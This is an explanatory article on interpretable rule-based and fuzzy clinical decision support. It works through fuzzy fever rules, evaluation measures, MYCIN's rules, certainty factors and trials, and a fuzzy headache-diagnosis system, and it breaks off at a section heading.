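# Interpretable rule-based and neuro-fuzzy classifiers in clinical decision support

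## Clinical rules, fuzzy sets and black-box models

Many doctors use the rule of thumb that a patient with a temperature of 38 °C or more and a fast pulse may have a serious infection and deserves a closer look. Software can apply this rule to every patient on a ward, including those nobody has examined for hours. If the rule is readable, a doctor can check the software's advice against the patient's condition and notice where the rule may fail. For example, a patient taking a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, may never have a pulse fast enough to meet it.

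Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as an estimate of risk or a suggested diagnosis. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace it to the 1970s, when the programs were time-consuming to use, connected poorly with other systems and often stayed inside universities. They cite an estimate that by 2013, 41% of US hospitals with electronic records also had decision support. Much of it does routine tasks, such as warning that two drugs interact or reminding a nurse that a blood sugar measurement is due. Programs that suggest diagnoses have had less influence. Sutton and colleagues attribute this partly to doctors' poor opinion of these programs, inaccuracy that often came from gaps in the data, and the need to type in findings by hand.

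The programs also differ in where their advice comes from. Sutton and colleagues call a system knowledge-based if it uses IF-THEN rules written by people. The program looks up the patient's data, checks which rules apply and shows the result. Other systems use machine learning or statistical pattern recognition, which introduces the black-box problem.

A black-box model is one whose path from input to output a person cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives two reasons for this: the model may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. Publishing a secret five-item score would let a doctor understand it, but publishing a deep neural network with millions of weights would do very little to make it understandable.

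An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can read and follow. Rudin doubts that any all-purpose definition exists, since what counts as readable depends on the field. For tables of measurements, which most systems in this field use, the number of parts in the model is a useful guide, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A list of five short rules therefore qualifies easily, while a set of 500 is a harder case even if each rule is clear on its own.

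People who want to keep a black-box model often add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Two common methods in medicine are SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour around one patient. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user does not know which. An explanation can also match the model's predictions but misdescribe how it computes them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that refers to race could reproduce the predictions quite well even though the model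 does not use race.

Readable rules avoid this difficulty only if the system shows them to the doctor. The 2018 analysis *Reasons For Physicians Not Adopting Clinical Decision Support Systems* points out that systems often present a suggestion without the guideline or evidence behind it, and that even a rule-based system is then a black box to the physician. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions under which US law exempts such software from regulation as a medical device. One is that the software should enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently.

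### Where a rule base comes from

A system's rule base is its full set of IF-THEN rules. The oldest way to build one is to ask experts or to translate a published guideline line by line. Every rule then has an author and a reason, and the builders need no patient records. However, they may not have checked the numbers in the rules against outcomes. Rules also become outdated as practice changes, and Sutton and colleagues list the difficulty of updating them as one of the standing problems of decision support.

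An algorithm can also learn the rules from data by searching the records of patients whose outcomes are known for the few conditions that best separate the sick from the healthy. Rudin describes a three-rule model that predicts reoffending from only age and the number of past crimes. A person could have written it without any data, but a search algorithm produced it. Such rules don't fit neatly into the division between knowledge-based systems and the rest, because a machine found them but anyone can read them. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, which is a question for studies on large patient records. Learned rules don't come with a reason, so a threshold of 37.6 °C may reflect biology or just the eleven patients who happened to fall on either side of it.

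The third route combines both approaches. Experts write the rules, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers in them. Neuro-fuzzy systems work this way, although some start without expert rules. They arrange a fuzzy rule base in layers, like a neural network, so that standard methods for training networks can adjust it. The design medical researchers use most is ANFIS, the adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system. Kuncheva and Steimann already saw medicine moving in this direction in *Fuzzy diagnosis* (1999). In early fuzzy systems, an expert decided what "high" meant, or the designer used common sense. By the late 1990s, researchers were increasingly extracting both the rules and the meanings of their words from data.

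Tuning can change what a rule means without changing its text. An algorithm that optimizes only for accuracy may stretch "normal temperature" and "high temperature" until they overlap almost completely, or may start "high" at 36.2 °C. A doctor who reads "IF temperature is high" will naturally assume the ordinary meaning, so anyone checking the system has to look at how its terms are defined as well as at the rules.

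### Crisp rules and fuzzy sets

The IF part of a rule is its antecedent, and the THEN part is its consequent. In a crisp rule, every condition is either true or false. An example is "temperature at least 38 °C", which is easy to apply and audit. However, it treats a patient at 37.9 °C the same as one at 36.5 °C and differently from one at 38.0 °C, even though an ordinary clinical thermometer has an error of about 0.1 °C.

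Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, proposed a different kind of category in *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965). He defined a fuzzy set as a class with a continuum of grades of membership. A function assigns each object a membership degree between 0 and 1, with higher values indicating a better fit. One of Zadeh's examples is the class of numbers "much greater than 1", to which 5 might belong to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95 and 500 fully. Zadeh called such a definition precise but subjective. It specifies exact degrees, but different people could choose different ones.

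The same can be done for a fever. Let the membership of a temperature T in "high temperature" be

high(T) = (T − 37) / 2, for T between 37 °C and 39 °C,

with 0 below that range and 1 above it. At 37.9 °C the degree is 0.45. This is a statement about how well 37.9 fits the word "high" and not a probability of anything, since the reading itself is not in doubt; Zadeh described the notion as "completely nonstatistical in nature".

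A fuzzy set smooths the boundary between "medium" and "high" blood pressure but does not determine whose boundary to use. Kuncheva and Steimann give the example of a systolic pressure of 145 mmHg, which might belong to "low" to degree 0, to "medium" to degree 0.4 and to "high" to degree 0.6. The measurement is certain, but experts disagree about how to label it. What is high for a patient whose pressure usually runs low may also be ordinary for another, and a pressure that counts as high during anaesthesia may be normal elsewhere.

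Rules built from such sets need versions of NOT, AND and OR that work on degrees. Zadeh defined NOT as 1 minus the degree, AND as the smaller of two degrees and OR as the larger. When all the degrees are 0 or 1, these definitions give the same results as ordinary logic. Intermediate degrees can give results that seem strange. For example, a temperature of 37.9 °C is "high AND not high" to degree 0.45, the smaller of 0.45 and 0.55, although this combination is impossible in ordinary logic. That may be a reasonable description of a borderline fever.

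A rule's firing strength is the degree to which a patient satisfies its whole antecedent. A fuzzy rule can apply partially, unlike a crisp rule, which either applies or does not. Several fuzzy rules with conflicting consequents can therefore apply to the same patient at once.

### One patient, two rules

Take a small rule base for the risk of serious infection, with the definition of "high temperature" above and a "fast pulse" that rises from 0 at 80 beats a minute to 1 at 120:

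- IF temperature is high AND pulse is fast, THEN risk is 0.8.
- IF temperature is not high, THEN risk is 0.1.

A patient arrives with a temperature of 37.9 °C and a pulse of 104. The temperature is high to degree 0.45. The pulse is fast to degree (104 − 80) / 40 = 0.6. The fever-and-pulse rule therefore fires at 0.45, the smaller of the two, and the no-fever rule fires at 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The system's output is the average of the two consequents, weighted by firing strength:

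(0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.1) / (0.45 + 0.55) = 0.415.

If the rule instead uses crisp conditions, a temperature of at least 38 °C and a pulse of at least 100, the same patient gets a risk of 0.1. If the nurse measures again and reads 38.1 °C, the risk jumps to 0.8. With the fuzzy conditions, the second reading raises it only from 0.415 to 0.485. Fuzzy rules are attractive for clinical use mainly because small differences in a measurement make small differences in the advice.

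The output also depends on choices in the arithmetic that the wording of the rules does not show. Many systems compute AND by multiplying the degrees instead of taking the smaller one. With multiplication, the fever-and-pulse rule fires at 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the output for the same patient falls from 0.415 to about 0.33.

The two rules also don't cover every patient. A patient with a temperature of 39.5 °C and a pulse of 75 fits neither antecedent to any degree, so the weights add up to zero and the weighted average is undefined. Because the rules are readable, a clinician can find that gap in a minute. Weak coverage is harder to spot. For a patient at 38.0 °C with a pulse of 104, both rules fire at 0.5 and the output is 0.45. For one at 38.8 °C with a pulse of 84, both rules fire at only 0.1, but the output is again 0.45. The rules barely apply to the second patient, but a clinician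 can't tell this from the output unless the designer displays the firing strengths beside it.

### Words or numbers after THEN

The rules above have words in their antecedents and numbers in their consequents. They are the simplest form of a design that Takagi and Sugeno (1985) developed in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control* and applied to water cleaning and steelmaking. In the fuller form, the consequent is a linear formula in the inputs, such as "THEN risk = 0.2 + 0.3 × (temperature − 37)". Each rule is then a small regression equation for its own fuzzy region, and the system blends the equations where the regions overlap.

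An older design uses words in both the condition and the conclusion of each rule. Mamdani (1974), in *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant*, used such rules to control a laboratory steam engine. Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, describe how they converted rules of thumb stated by a human operator into an automatic strategy. They had meant to study how people might interact with a learning controller, but the operator's rules alone worked far better than they had expected.

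In a Mamdani system, the fever rules would end in "THEN risk is high" and "THEN risk is low", where "high risk" and "low risk" are themselves fuzzy sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The program first finds each rule's firing strength as before. It then cuts off the rule's consequent set at that height, so for the patient at 37.9 °C, membership in "high risk" cannot exceed 0.45 and membership in "low risk" cannot exceed 0.55. Finally, it combines the two clipped sets by taking the larger value at every point. If the user wants a single number, the program defuzzifies the combined set, usually by calculating its centre of gravity. Suppose "low risk" has membership 1 at a risk of 0, 0.5 at 0.25 and 0 from 0.5 upwards, and "high risk" is its mirror image. With the scale reduced to five evenly spaced points, the centre of gravity for this patient is about 0.47.

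Whether a Mamdani or a Sugeno system suits a doctor better depends on what the doctor wants to check. A Mamdani rule is written entirely in words, but its numerical output depends on the shapes of the consequent sets and the method of defuzzification, and few clinicians will have a view on either. A doctor can directly challenge a Sugeno rule with a constant consequent, such as "risk is 0.8". This advantage fades when the consequents are linear formulas. If the rule base uses ten measurements, each consequent has eleven coefficients, and the rules are about as readable as a regression table. Designers who want to fit a system to data still tend to prefer the Sugeno form, because least squares can estimate the consequents directly.

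In both designs, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each measurement has three labels (low, normal, high) and the rules are to cover every combination, two measurements need 9 rules, five need 243 and ten need 59,049, which is too many for anyone to read. Practical systems therefore use few inputs, leave out some combinations or prune the rule base after training. Some abandon readability altogether, so a fuzzy system is not necessarily a readable one. Kuncheva and Steimann note that designers can use fuzzy sets inside a black box, like any other mathematics, to gain accuracy, and that calling a system "fuzzy" does not guarantee any improvement over a conventional one.

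### Measuring whether the advice is any good

A rule can be clear and wrong, so a rule base needs testing on patients. Sutton and colleagues single out as effective a fuzzy program for peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, which took 24 symptoms and test results and reached 93% accuracy against the judgement of experts. A single percentage like that hides which mistakes a program makes. A table of counts brings them out. Suppose researchers test the fever rules on 200 patients, 40 of whom turn out to have a serious infection, and flag everyone whose output is 0.4 or more (the counts are invented):

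| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 136 | 144 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 136 of 160, or 85%. Overall accuracy is 84%, only four percentage points higher than a program would score if it never flagged anyone.

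The probability that a flagged patient is infected depends on how common infection is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. Of the 56 flagged patients in the table, 32 (57%) are infected. In a clinic where only one patient in fifty has a serious infection, the same system, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would flag 16 of the 20 infected patients in every 1,000 and 147 of the 980 others. About nine in ten flags would then be false alarms.

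Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more infections but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 200 patients form 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs. If the system reported only "flagged" or "not flagged", it would rank 4,352 pairs correctly and leave 1,856 tied, for an AUC of 0.825. A graded output can break those ties, and will tend to break them correctly if the grading is informative.

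The AUC measures only discrimination, the ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. Halving every score in the test leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged, but a patient whose predicted risk was 0.8 now appears to have a risk of 0.4. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of about 0.4 should have the condition. Nothing guarantees this in the fever example. Somebody chose its values of 0.8 and 0.1 by hand, and the 0.415 for the patient at 37.9 °C looks like a probability only because it lies between 0 and 1.

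*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) warns that poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment, and notes that studies report discrimination more often than calibration. It recommends judging medical models mainly on discrimination, calibration and utility, meaning whether decisions made with the model are better on average. It strongly criticizes some popular alternatives, including the F1 score, which is common in machine learning but ignores true negatives. In the table, these are the 136 healthy patients whom the system correctly classified as healthy.

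Any performance measure is most informative when the test patients are new. External validation tests a finished model, without readjusting it, on patients from a different place or time than those used to build it. Another hospital may see fewer infections, or take temperatures in the ear instead of the mouth. A model can look well calibrated on held-out patients from its own hospital simply because they come from the same population as the training patients.

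Kuncheva and Steimann asked how to define sensitivity and specificity for a diagnosis that is itself a matter of degree, and observed that most fuzzy diagnostic systems avoid the question by converting their output to a crisp answer at the end. They thought this a mistake, since the indecision lies in the medical problem and no algorithm can remove it. A graded output can be useful as it stands where treatment comes in degrees, as with the dose of a drug for mild hypertension. But a patient either has an operation or does not. Once a hospital acts on the fever rules at a cut-off of 0.4, the decision again has a sharp threshold, which for a patient with a pulse of 104 is now about 37.86 °C instead of 38 °C.

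Four questions apply to every system of this kind, from the expert-written advisers of the 1970s to rules that language models wrote in 2026. The first is whether a clinician can read the whole rule base and the definitions of its terms, not just one attractive rule in a figure. The second is whether the system discriminates in patients whose data were not used to build it. The third is whether its output expresses uncertainty as a calibrated risk, as a degree of membership, or not at all. The fourth is how many patients these answers rest on, and in particular how many had the condition. The table above has forty infected patients, so one more missed infection would lower sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points. With five infected patients, it would lower it by 20.

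## MYCIN, an early adviser built from expert rules

In the early 1970s a group at Stanford University wanted a program to check doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn about bad ones. Its members included the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan, the clinical pharmacologist Stanley Cohen and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had recently become interested in artificial intelligence. As they recount in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, they soon realised that the program would have to be an expert at choosing antibiotics before it could criticise doctors' choices. A program that checked prescriptions would also have needed data from three separate Stanford computers. They therefore built an adviser that doctors would consult at a terminal, and named it MYCIN after the ending of many antibiotics' names.

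The medical knowledge came at first from Cohen and from Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician. The group considered storing it as a network of linked facts, but Cohen and Axline found rules easier to understand and criticise. They stated rules at meetings, and Shortliffe quickly produced a working prototype that let them see the effects of those rules. By 1975 MYCIN had 200 rules about bacteria in the blood. Rules for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, later brought the total to about 500. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers and includes its negative results.

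Van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives Rule 036 as an example. In slightly plainer English than the program's own translation, it reads:

- IF the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), AND it is rod-shaped, AND it grows without oxygen, THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN stored each rule as code and generated the English version from it. It could do this because the programmers built every rule from the same 60 or so building blocks, each with its own translation template.

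### From the goal back to the question

MYCIN used backward chaining, which meant it started from a goal and searched for rules whose THEN part would settle it. When a rule's IF part needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal. If the rules could not supply the fact, the program prompted the doctor for it.

In one of van Melle's examples, the doctor has reached question 34, on whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. Three rules connect this question to the choice of treatment:

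- Rule 090: if the infection and the organism's identity are known, and the organism is causing significant disease, it definitely requires therapy (1.0).
- Rule 032: if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism is not a contaminant, there is strong evidence of significant disease (0.9).
- Rule 039: if the culture is of blood, the organism is gram-positive and someone added penicillinase, there is weak evidence that it is a contaminant (0.4).

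To decide which organisms to treat, the program had to establish significant disease, which required ruling out contamination. It already had the first two facts for Rule 039, so it asked for the third.

Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY. The screen then showed Rule 039, listing the conditions already met separately from the one in question. A second WHY brought up Rule 032, and a third brought up Rule 090. The HOW command showed where a fact had come from. In this consultation, the doctor used it to ask how the program had established the organism's identity. The program showed that, because the doctor had been unsure at question 9, it had used Rule 084 to conclude that the organism was a group A streptococcus, with a certainty of only 0.29. MYCIN treated anything above 0.2 as known. Without the HOW command, a doctor reading the "definite" Rule 090 could easily have missed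 how weak the identification was.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record behind these answers. During each consultation the program stored a tree of its goals, the rules it tried for each, and the reason any rule failed. It could therefore also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus in another case, it cited a rule that would have required a round organism and reported that this one was not round. The rules shown on the screen were the ones that produced the advice, so Rudin's objection that post hoc explanations may misdescribe the model does not apply.

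The rules were also the only explanation the doctor could get. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the program answered WHY only by showing which rule needed the fact and what that rule would conclude. A doctor who wanted to know why penicillinase has any bearing on contamination got no answer. William Clancey, who worked on the project as a student, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that the rules were condensed from underlying models of disease, and that only those models could justify them.

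MYCIN's builders note in *Major Lessons from This Work* that a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods) and a chance association (one hospital's *E. coli* patients happen to include more left-handers) would look the same when written as MYCIN rules. They declined to publish the rule base for doctors and students because the rules were "not readable as text" and made more sense in use than in isolation. A doctor could follow any single line of reasoning in MYCIN, but reading all 500 rules would not have given a clear picture of how it diagnosed infections.

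### Certainty factors

The 0.6 in Rule 036 is a certainty factor, which can range from −1 (certainly false) through 0 (no evidence either way) to 1 (certainly true). Facts also had certainty factors, and a doctor could attach one to an answer. The program took the smallest certainty among a rule's conditions, as Zadeh did for AND, and multiplied it by the rule's factor. If the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape but only 0.7 certain that the organism grows without oxygen, Rule 036 supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty factor of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

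When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x).

With 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, whichever rule is applied first. The first rule covers 60% of the distance to certainty, and the second covers 40% of what remains.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble, because the program at first combined the evidence for and against separately and subtracted one total from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives an example in which eight or nine supporting rules could raise a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then drop it to 0.199. That was just below the threshold of 0.2, so the program discarded the hypothesis. From about 1977 the builders divided the sum of the two signed factors by 1 minus the smaller of their absolute values. In the same example, this gives 0.199 / 0.2, or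 more than 0.99.

A certainty factor is neither a membership degree nor a probability. For positive evidence, it was meant to describe how far the evidence moves belief towards certainty. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) its probability afterwards, the factor is roughly

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

Adams's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (first published in 1976) used this definition to show that the factors can rank diagnoses wrongly. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more likely, but its certainty factor is 0.5 and the second's is 0.75.

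Adams also showed that the formula for combining positive factors follows from ordinary probability theory if the pieces of evidence are statistically independent, both among patients in general and within the groups with and without the disease. These conditions are much stricter than they sound. If a finding proves a disease, no other finding that is independent in this sense can have any diagnostic value. If a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding has a factor of 0.7, a second independent finding in favour of the disease can have a factor of at most about 0.04. An expert could still assign 0.7 to both findings.

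The original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used, so Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, looked for definitions that would fit the formulas. Even with these definitions, the pieces of evidence had to be independent both when the hypothesis was true and when it was false, and the network of inferences had to form a tree. Heckerman judged that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. They fail, for example, for fever and a high white cell count, which tend to rise together in a severe infection. If each finding supported a diagnosis with a certainty factor of 0.6, the formula would give a combined value of 0.84, although the second finding may add little to the first.

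The builders knew about this problem and had partly caused it by choosing overlapping rules, so that a missing test result would not disable the program. They relied on rule writers to put related findings into one rule or to lower the factors. They eventually conceded that their attempt to justify the factors by probability theory "was flawed". Many of the numbers also mixed likelihood with danger. For a burned patient, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. The builders defended their approach on practical grounds. Experts were unwilling to supply the many separate probabilities and costs that a proper calculation needed, and MYCIN only had to find a group of organisms worth treating, not a single best diagnosis. Adams accepted that the program worked despite the flaws in its theory, probably because its chains of reasoning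 were short and its hypotheses simple.

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the exact numbers mattered. They rounded every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale and ran ten meningitis cases again:

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a changed list of organisms (of 10) | Cases with a changed treatment (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
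| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Even when the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, seven of the ten patients got the same treatment, so an expert's choice between 0.7 and 0.8 seemed to matter little. Some of this stability arose because one antibiotic often covers several organisms. The experiment also left the combining formula unchanged, so it did not test the effect of counting overlapping evidence twice, which was the critics' main concern. Shortliffe later sided with the critics. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended belief networks as a way around many of the certainty-factor model's limitations. Belief networks resemble that model but are based on probability theory.

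### Ten cases of meningitis

MYCIN's best-known evaluation, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, had used the same ten cases. An earlier study on blood infections had been hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the right treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore hid the source of each prescription.

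A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The selection had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries and gave the same summaries to five Stanford infectious disease faculty members, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them. They rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two ratings count as acceptable in this table:

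| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
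| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best faculty member. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group (p < 0.01). This is unsurprising given the student's score of 30%, and it does not establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty. Each prescriber's 80 ratings consist of eight opinions on each of ten patients, so one patient on whom the judges agreed could move a prescriber's score by ten percentage points.

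In the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many judges wanted a second drug or a different combination. In one of these cases, four of the eight judges chose penicillin alone. The ratings therefore partly measure how cautious a judge is before the laboratory has identified the organism. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they used two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which required only one drug or none.

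Ten varied cases are enough to show that a program can handle hard problems at roughly the level of specialists, and the blinding makes this result more credible. They are too few to rank MYCIN against the faculty or to estimate how often it would make a dangerous mistake. A program that missed a treatable organism in 10% of cases would still have about a 35% chance of getting through ten cases without a miss. The study could not measure specificity because all ten patients had infectious meningitis. It also assessed prescriptions on paper, not their effect on patients. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation, and explained that each judge already had 100 prescriptions to assess. They also said that tests on several hundred other cases had confirmed MYCIN's competence.

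### Why hospitals never used it

MYCIN never entered routine care, and its builders never ran the ward trial they had planned. They mainly blamed how poorly the program fitted into a doctor's day. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains that a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions in a typical session, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. This could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The doctor could not volunteer an important fact before the program asked about it. Most physicians were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, so they had little reason to put up with the inconvenience.

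Legal liability played a less direct part. The builders had put so much work into WHY and HOW partly because they thought a doctor who prescribed a drug without understanding the alternatives might be negligent. In a survey they began in 1980, physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement for such a program. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications among the unanswered questions. But no hospital ever had to decide who would be responsible for MYCIN's mistakes, so liability remained a worry about future use and did not stop the project.

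The labour of writing and maintaining rules was a more serious obstacle. An expert usually stated a rule in English, a programmer converted it into code, and then somebody had to choose its certainty factor. In 1976 Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, used values as low as 0.05 and 0.1 so that several weak signs could add up. Two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19, which the program ignored, but three combine to 0.27, which it acted on. Clancey objected in an email that such rules no longer made sense on their own. Jan Aikins, another member of the group, doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the performance of Yu's rules.

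Attempts to let experts enter rules without a programmer's help largely failed, and the best way the group found to reconcile different experts was to put one person in charge of the whole rule base. Clancey later recalled that building a rule base took people and money as well as the work of generating rules, which language models can now do. Axline and Yu were both leaving Stanford, and funding for the medical side ended after three years. The group stopped developing the rules in 1978. Within five years the rules were badly out of date, mainly because new antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of many common infections.

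For their next program, ONCOCIN, MYCIN's builders chose a problem where these obstacles were smaller. ONCOCIN advised on chemotherapy for cancer patients in clinical studies, whose written protocols already contained most of the rules. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering data on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in. The designers deliberately left out reasoning with uncertain rules. Stanford's cancer clinic began using ONCOCIN on a limited scale in May 1981.

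## Diagnostic criteria written as fuzzy rules for headache, infection and sepsis

ONCOCIN's builders could copy most of their rules from written treatment protocols. In some areas of diagnosis, specialists have agreed on criteria for identifying a condition, so developers can similarly start from these and avoid much of the slow work of questioning experts. But the criteria set sharp limits, such as five attacks, 38 °C or one hour, and many patients fall just outside them. Three systems, for headache, hospital infections and sepsis, keep the published criteria but replace some of the limits with fuzzy sets.

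No blood test or scan can confirm migraine or tension-type headache, so doctors depend on what patients tell them. The *International Classification of Headache Disorders*, now in its third edition (ICHD-3), defines migraine without aura by four criteria:

- A: at least five attacks.
- B: attacks that last 4 to 72 hours if untreated.
- C: at least two of four features, namely pain on one side, a pulsating quality, moderate or severe intensity, and worsening with routine physical activity.
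- D: nausea or vomiting, or sensitivity to both light and sound.

A patient who meets all but one of the migraine criteria has "probable migraine", which is a diagnostic category, not a statement about probability. Tension-type headache has four criteria, including at least ten attacks, and also has a "probable" form.

Patients are often unsure how many headache attacks they have had, how long these lasted and how much they hurt. Experienced doctors allow for this, but a program that applies the criteria literally cannot. *Clinical decision support system using hierarchical fuzzy diagnosis model* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a program designed to imitate these doctors. It was built for general practitioners and junior doctors in China, where diagnostic accuracy in an earlier population study was 13.8% for migraine and 5.6% for tension-type headache.

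### From symptoms to a diagnosis

The program handles only patients who remain after a doctor has excluded headaches caused by another illness, migraine with aura, cluster headache and chronic headache. It then works upwards through three levels. At the lowest level, a small fuzzy rule base decides whether the pain meets criterion C. Two of its rules for migraine differ in a single word:

- IF the pain is on both sides, AND it does not throb, AND it is mild, AND physical activity makes it worse, THEN criterion C is not met.
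- IF the pain is on both sides, AND it does not throb, AND it is moderate, AND physical activity makes it worse, THEN criterion C is met.

Such a patient has one of the four features and needs one more, so the result depends on pain intensity. A pain score near the boundary is partly "mild" and partly "moderate", so both rules fire and the criterion is partly met.

The middle level checks criterion D with yes-or-no logic. The top level produces the diagnosis from the results for C and D and two fuzzy inputs, the number and duration of the attacks. Splitting the rules into levels keeps the rule base small. With three labels for intensity, three for the number of attacks and five for duration, a single table covering every combination of inputs would need 720 rules. The split version needs at most 24 rules for criterion C and 60 for the diagnosis.

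The article prints only four of its 84 rules as examples, although the rules are short and a clinician could read them all. Two of the four describe the duration of the attacks as "general", which is not in the article's list of duration labels, which runs from "very short" to "very long".

### A patient with four attacks

Yin and colleagues describe a 42-year-old woman who had had four headaches in three months. The pain was one-sided, pulsating, mild to moderate and worse with activity, and it came with nausea and vomiting. She clearly met criteria C and D. But four attacks are one too few for criterion A, and some of hers had lasted only two hours, which is too short for criterion B. Because she missed two criteria, she did not qualify even for probable migraine, but the headache experts gave her that diagnosis.

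In the program, four attacks are "low" to degree 1/3 and "moderate" to degree 1/2, so rules for different diagnoses fire together. Their total firing strengths were 0.25 for migraine, 0.75 for probable migraine and 0.33 for neither. The program gives these outcomes the values 2, 1 and 0 and takes the weighted average:

(0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.33 × 0) / (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.33) = 0.94.

The nearest value is 1, so the program diagnosed probable migraine, as the experts had. A parallel calculation for tension-type headache gave 0. Yin and colleagues write that the fuzzy stage starts only when the ordinary rules have found a probable headache. That does not fit this patient, for whom the ordinary criteria gave no diagnosis at all.

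The averaging can turn conflicting evidence into a diagnosis that no rule supports. If the rules for migraine and for "neither" each fired at 0.5 and no rule for probable migraine fired, the output would be exactly 1, which the program would report as probable migraine.

Rounding to the nearest diagnosis also brings back a sharp boundary. In the same article, a 38-year-old woman who had had three mild headaches of about 20 minutes each scored 0.52 for tension-type headache. A score below 0.5 would have been rounded to no diagnosis. She received the same "probable" label as the first patient, who scored 0.94.

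A doctor who doubts the program's answer can click a button labelled "Diagnostic criteria", which displays the text of ICHD-3 but not the softened criteria the program used. For the woman with four attacks, that text would contradict the diagnosis on the screen. MYCIN's HOW command, by contrast, listed the rules that led to a conclusion.

### Agreement with three experts

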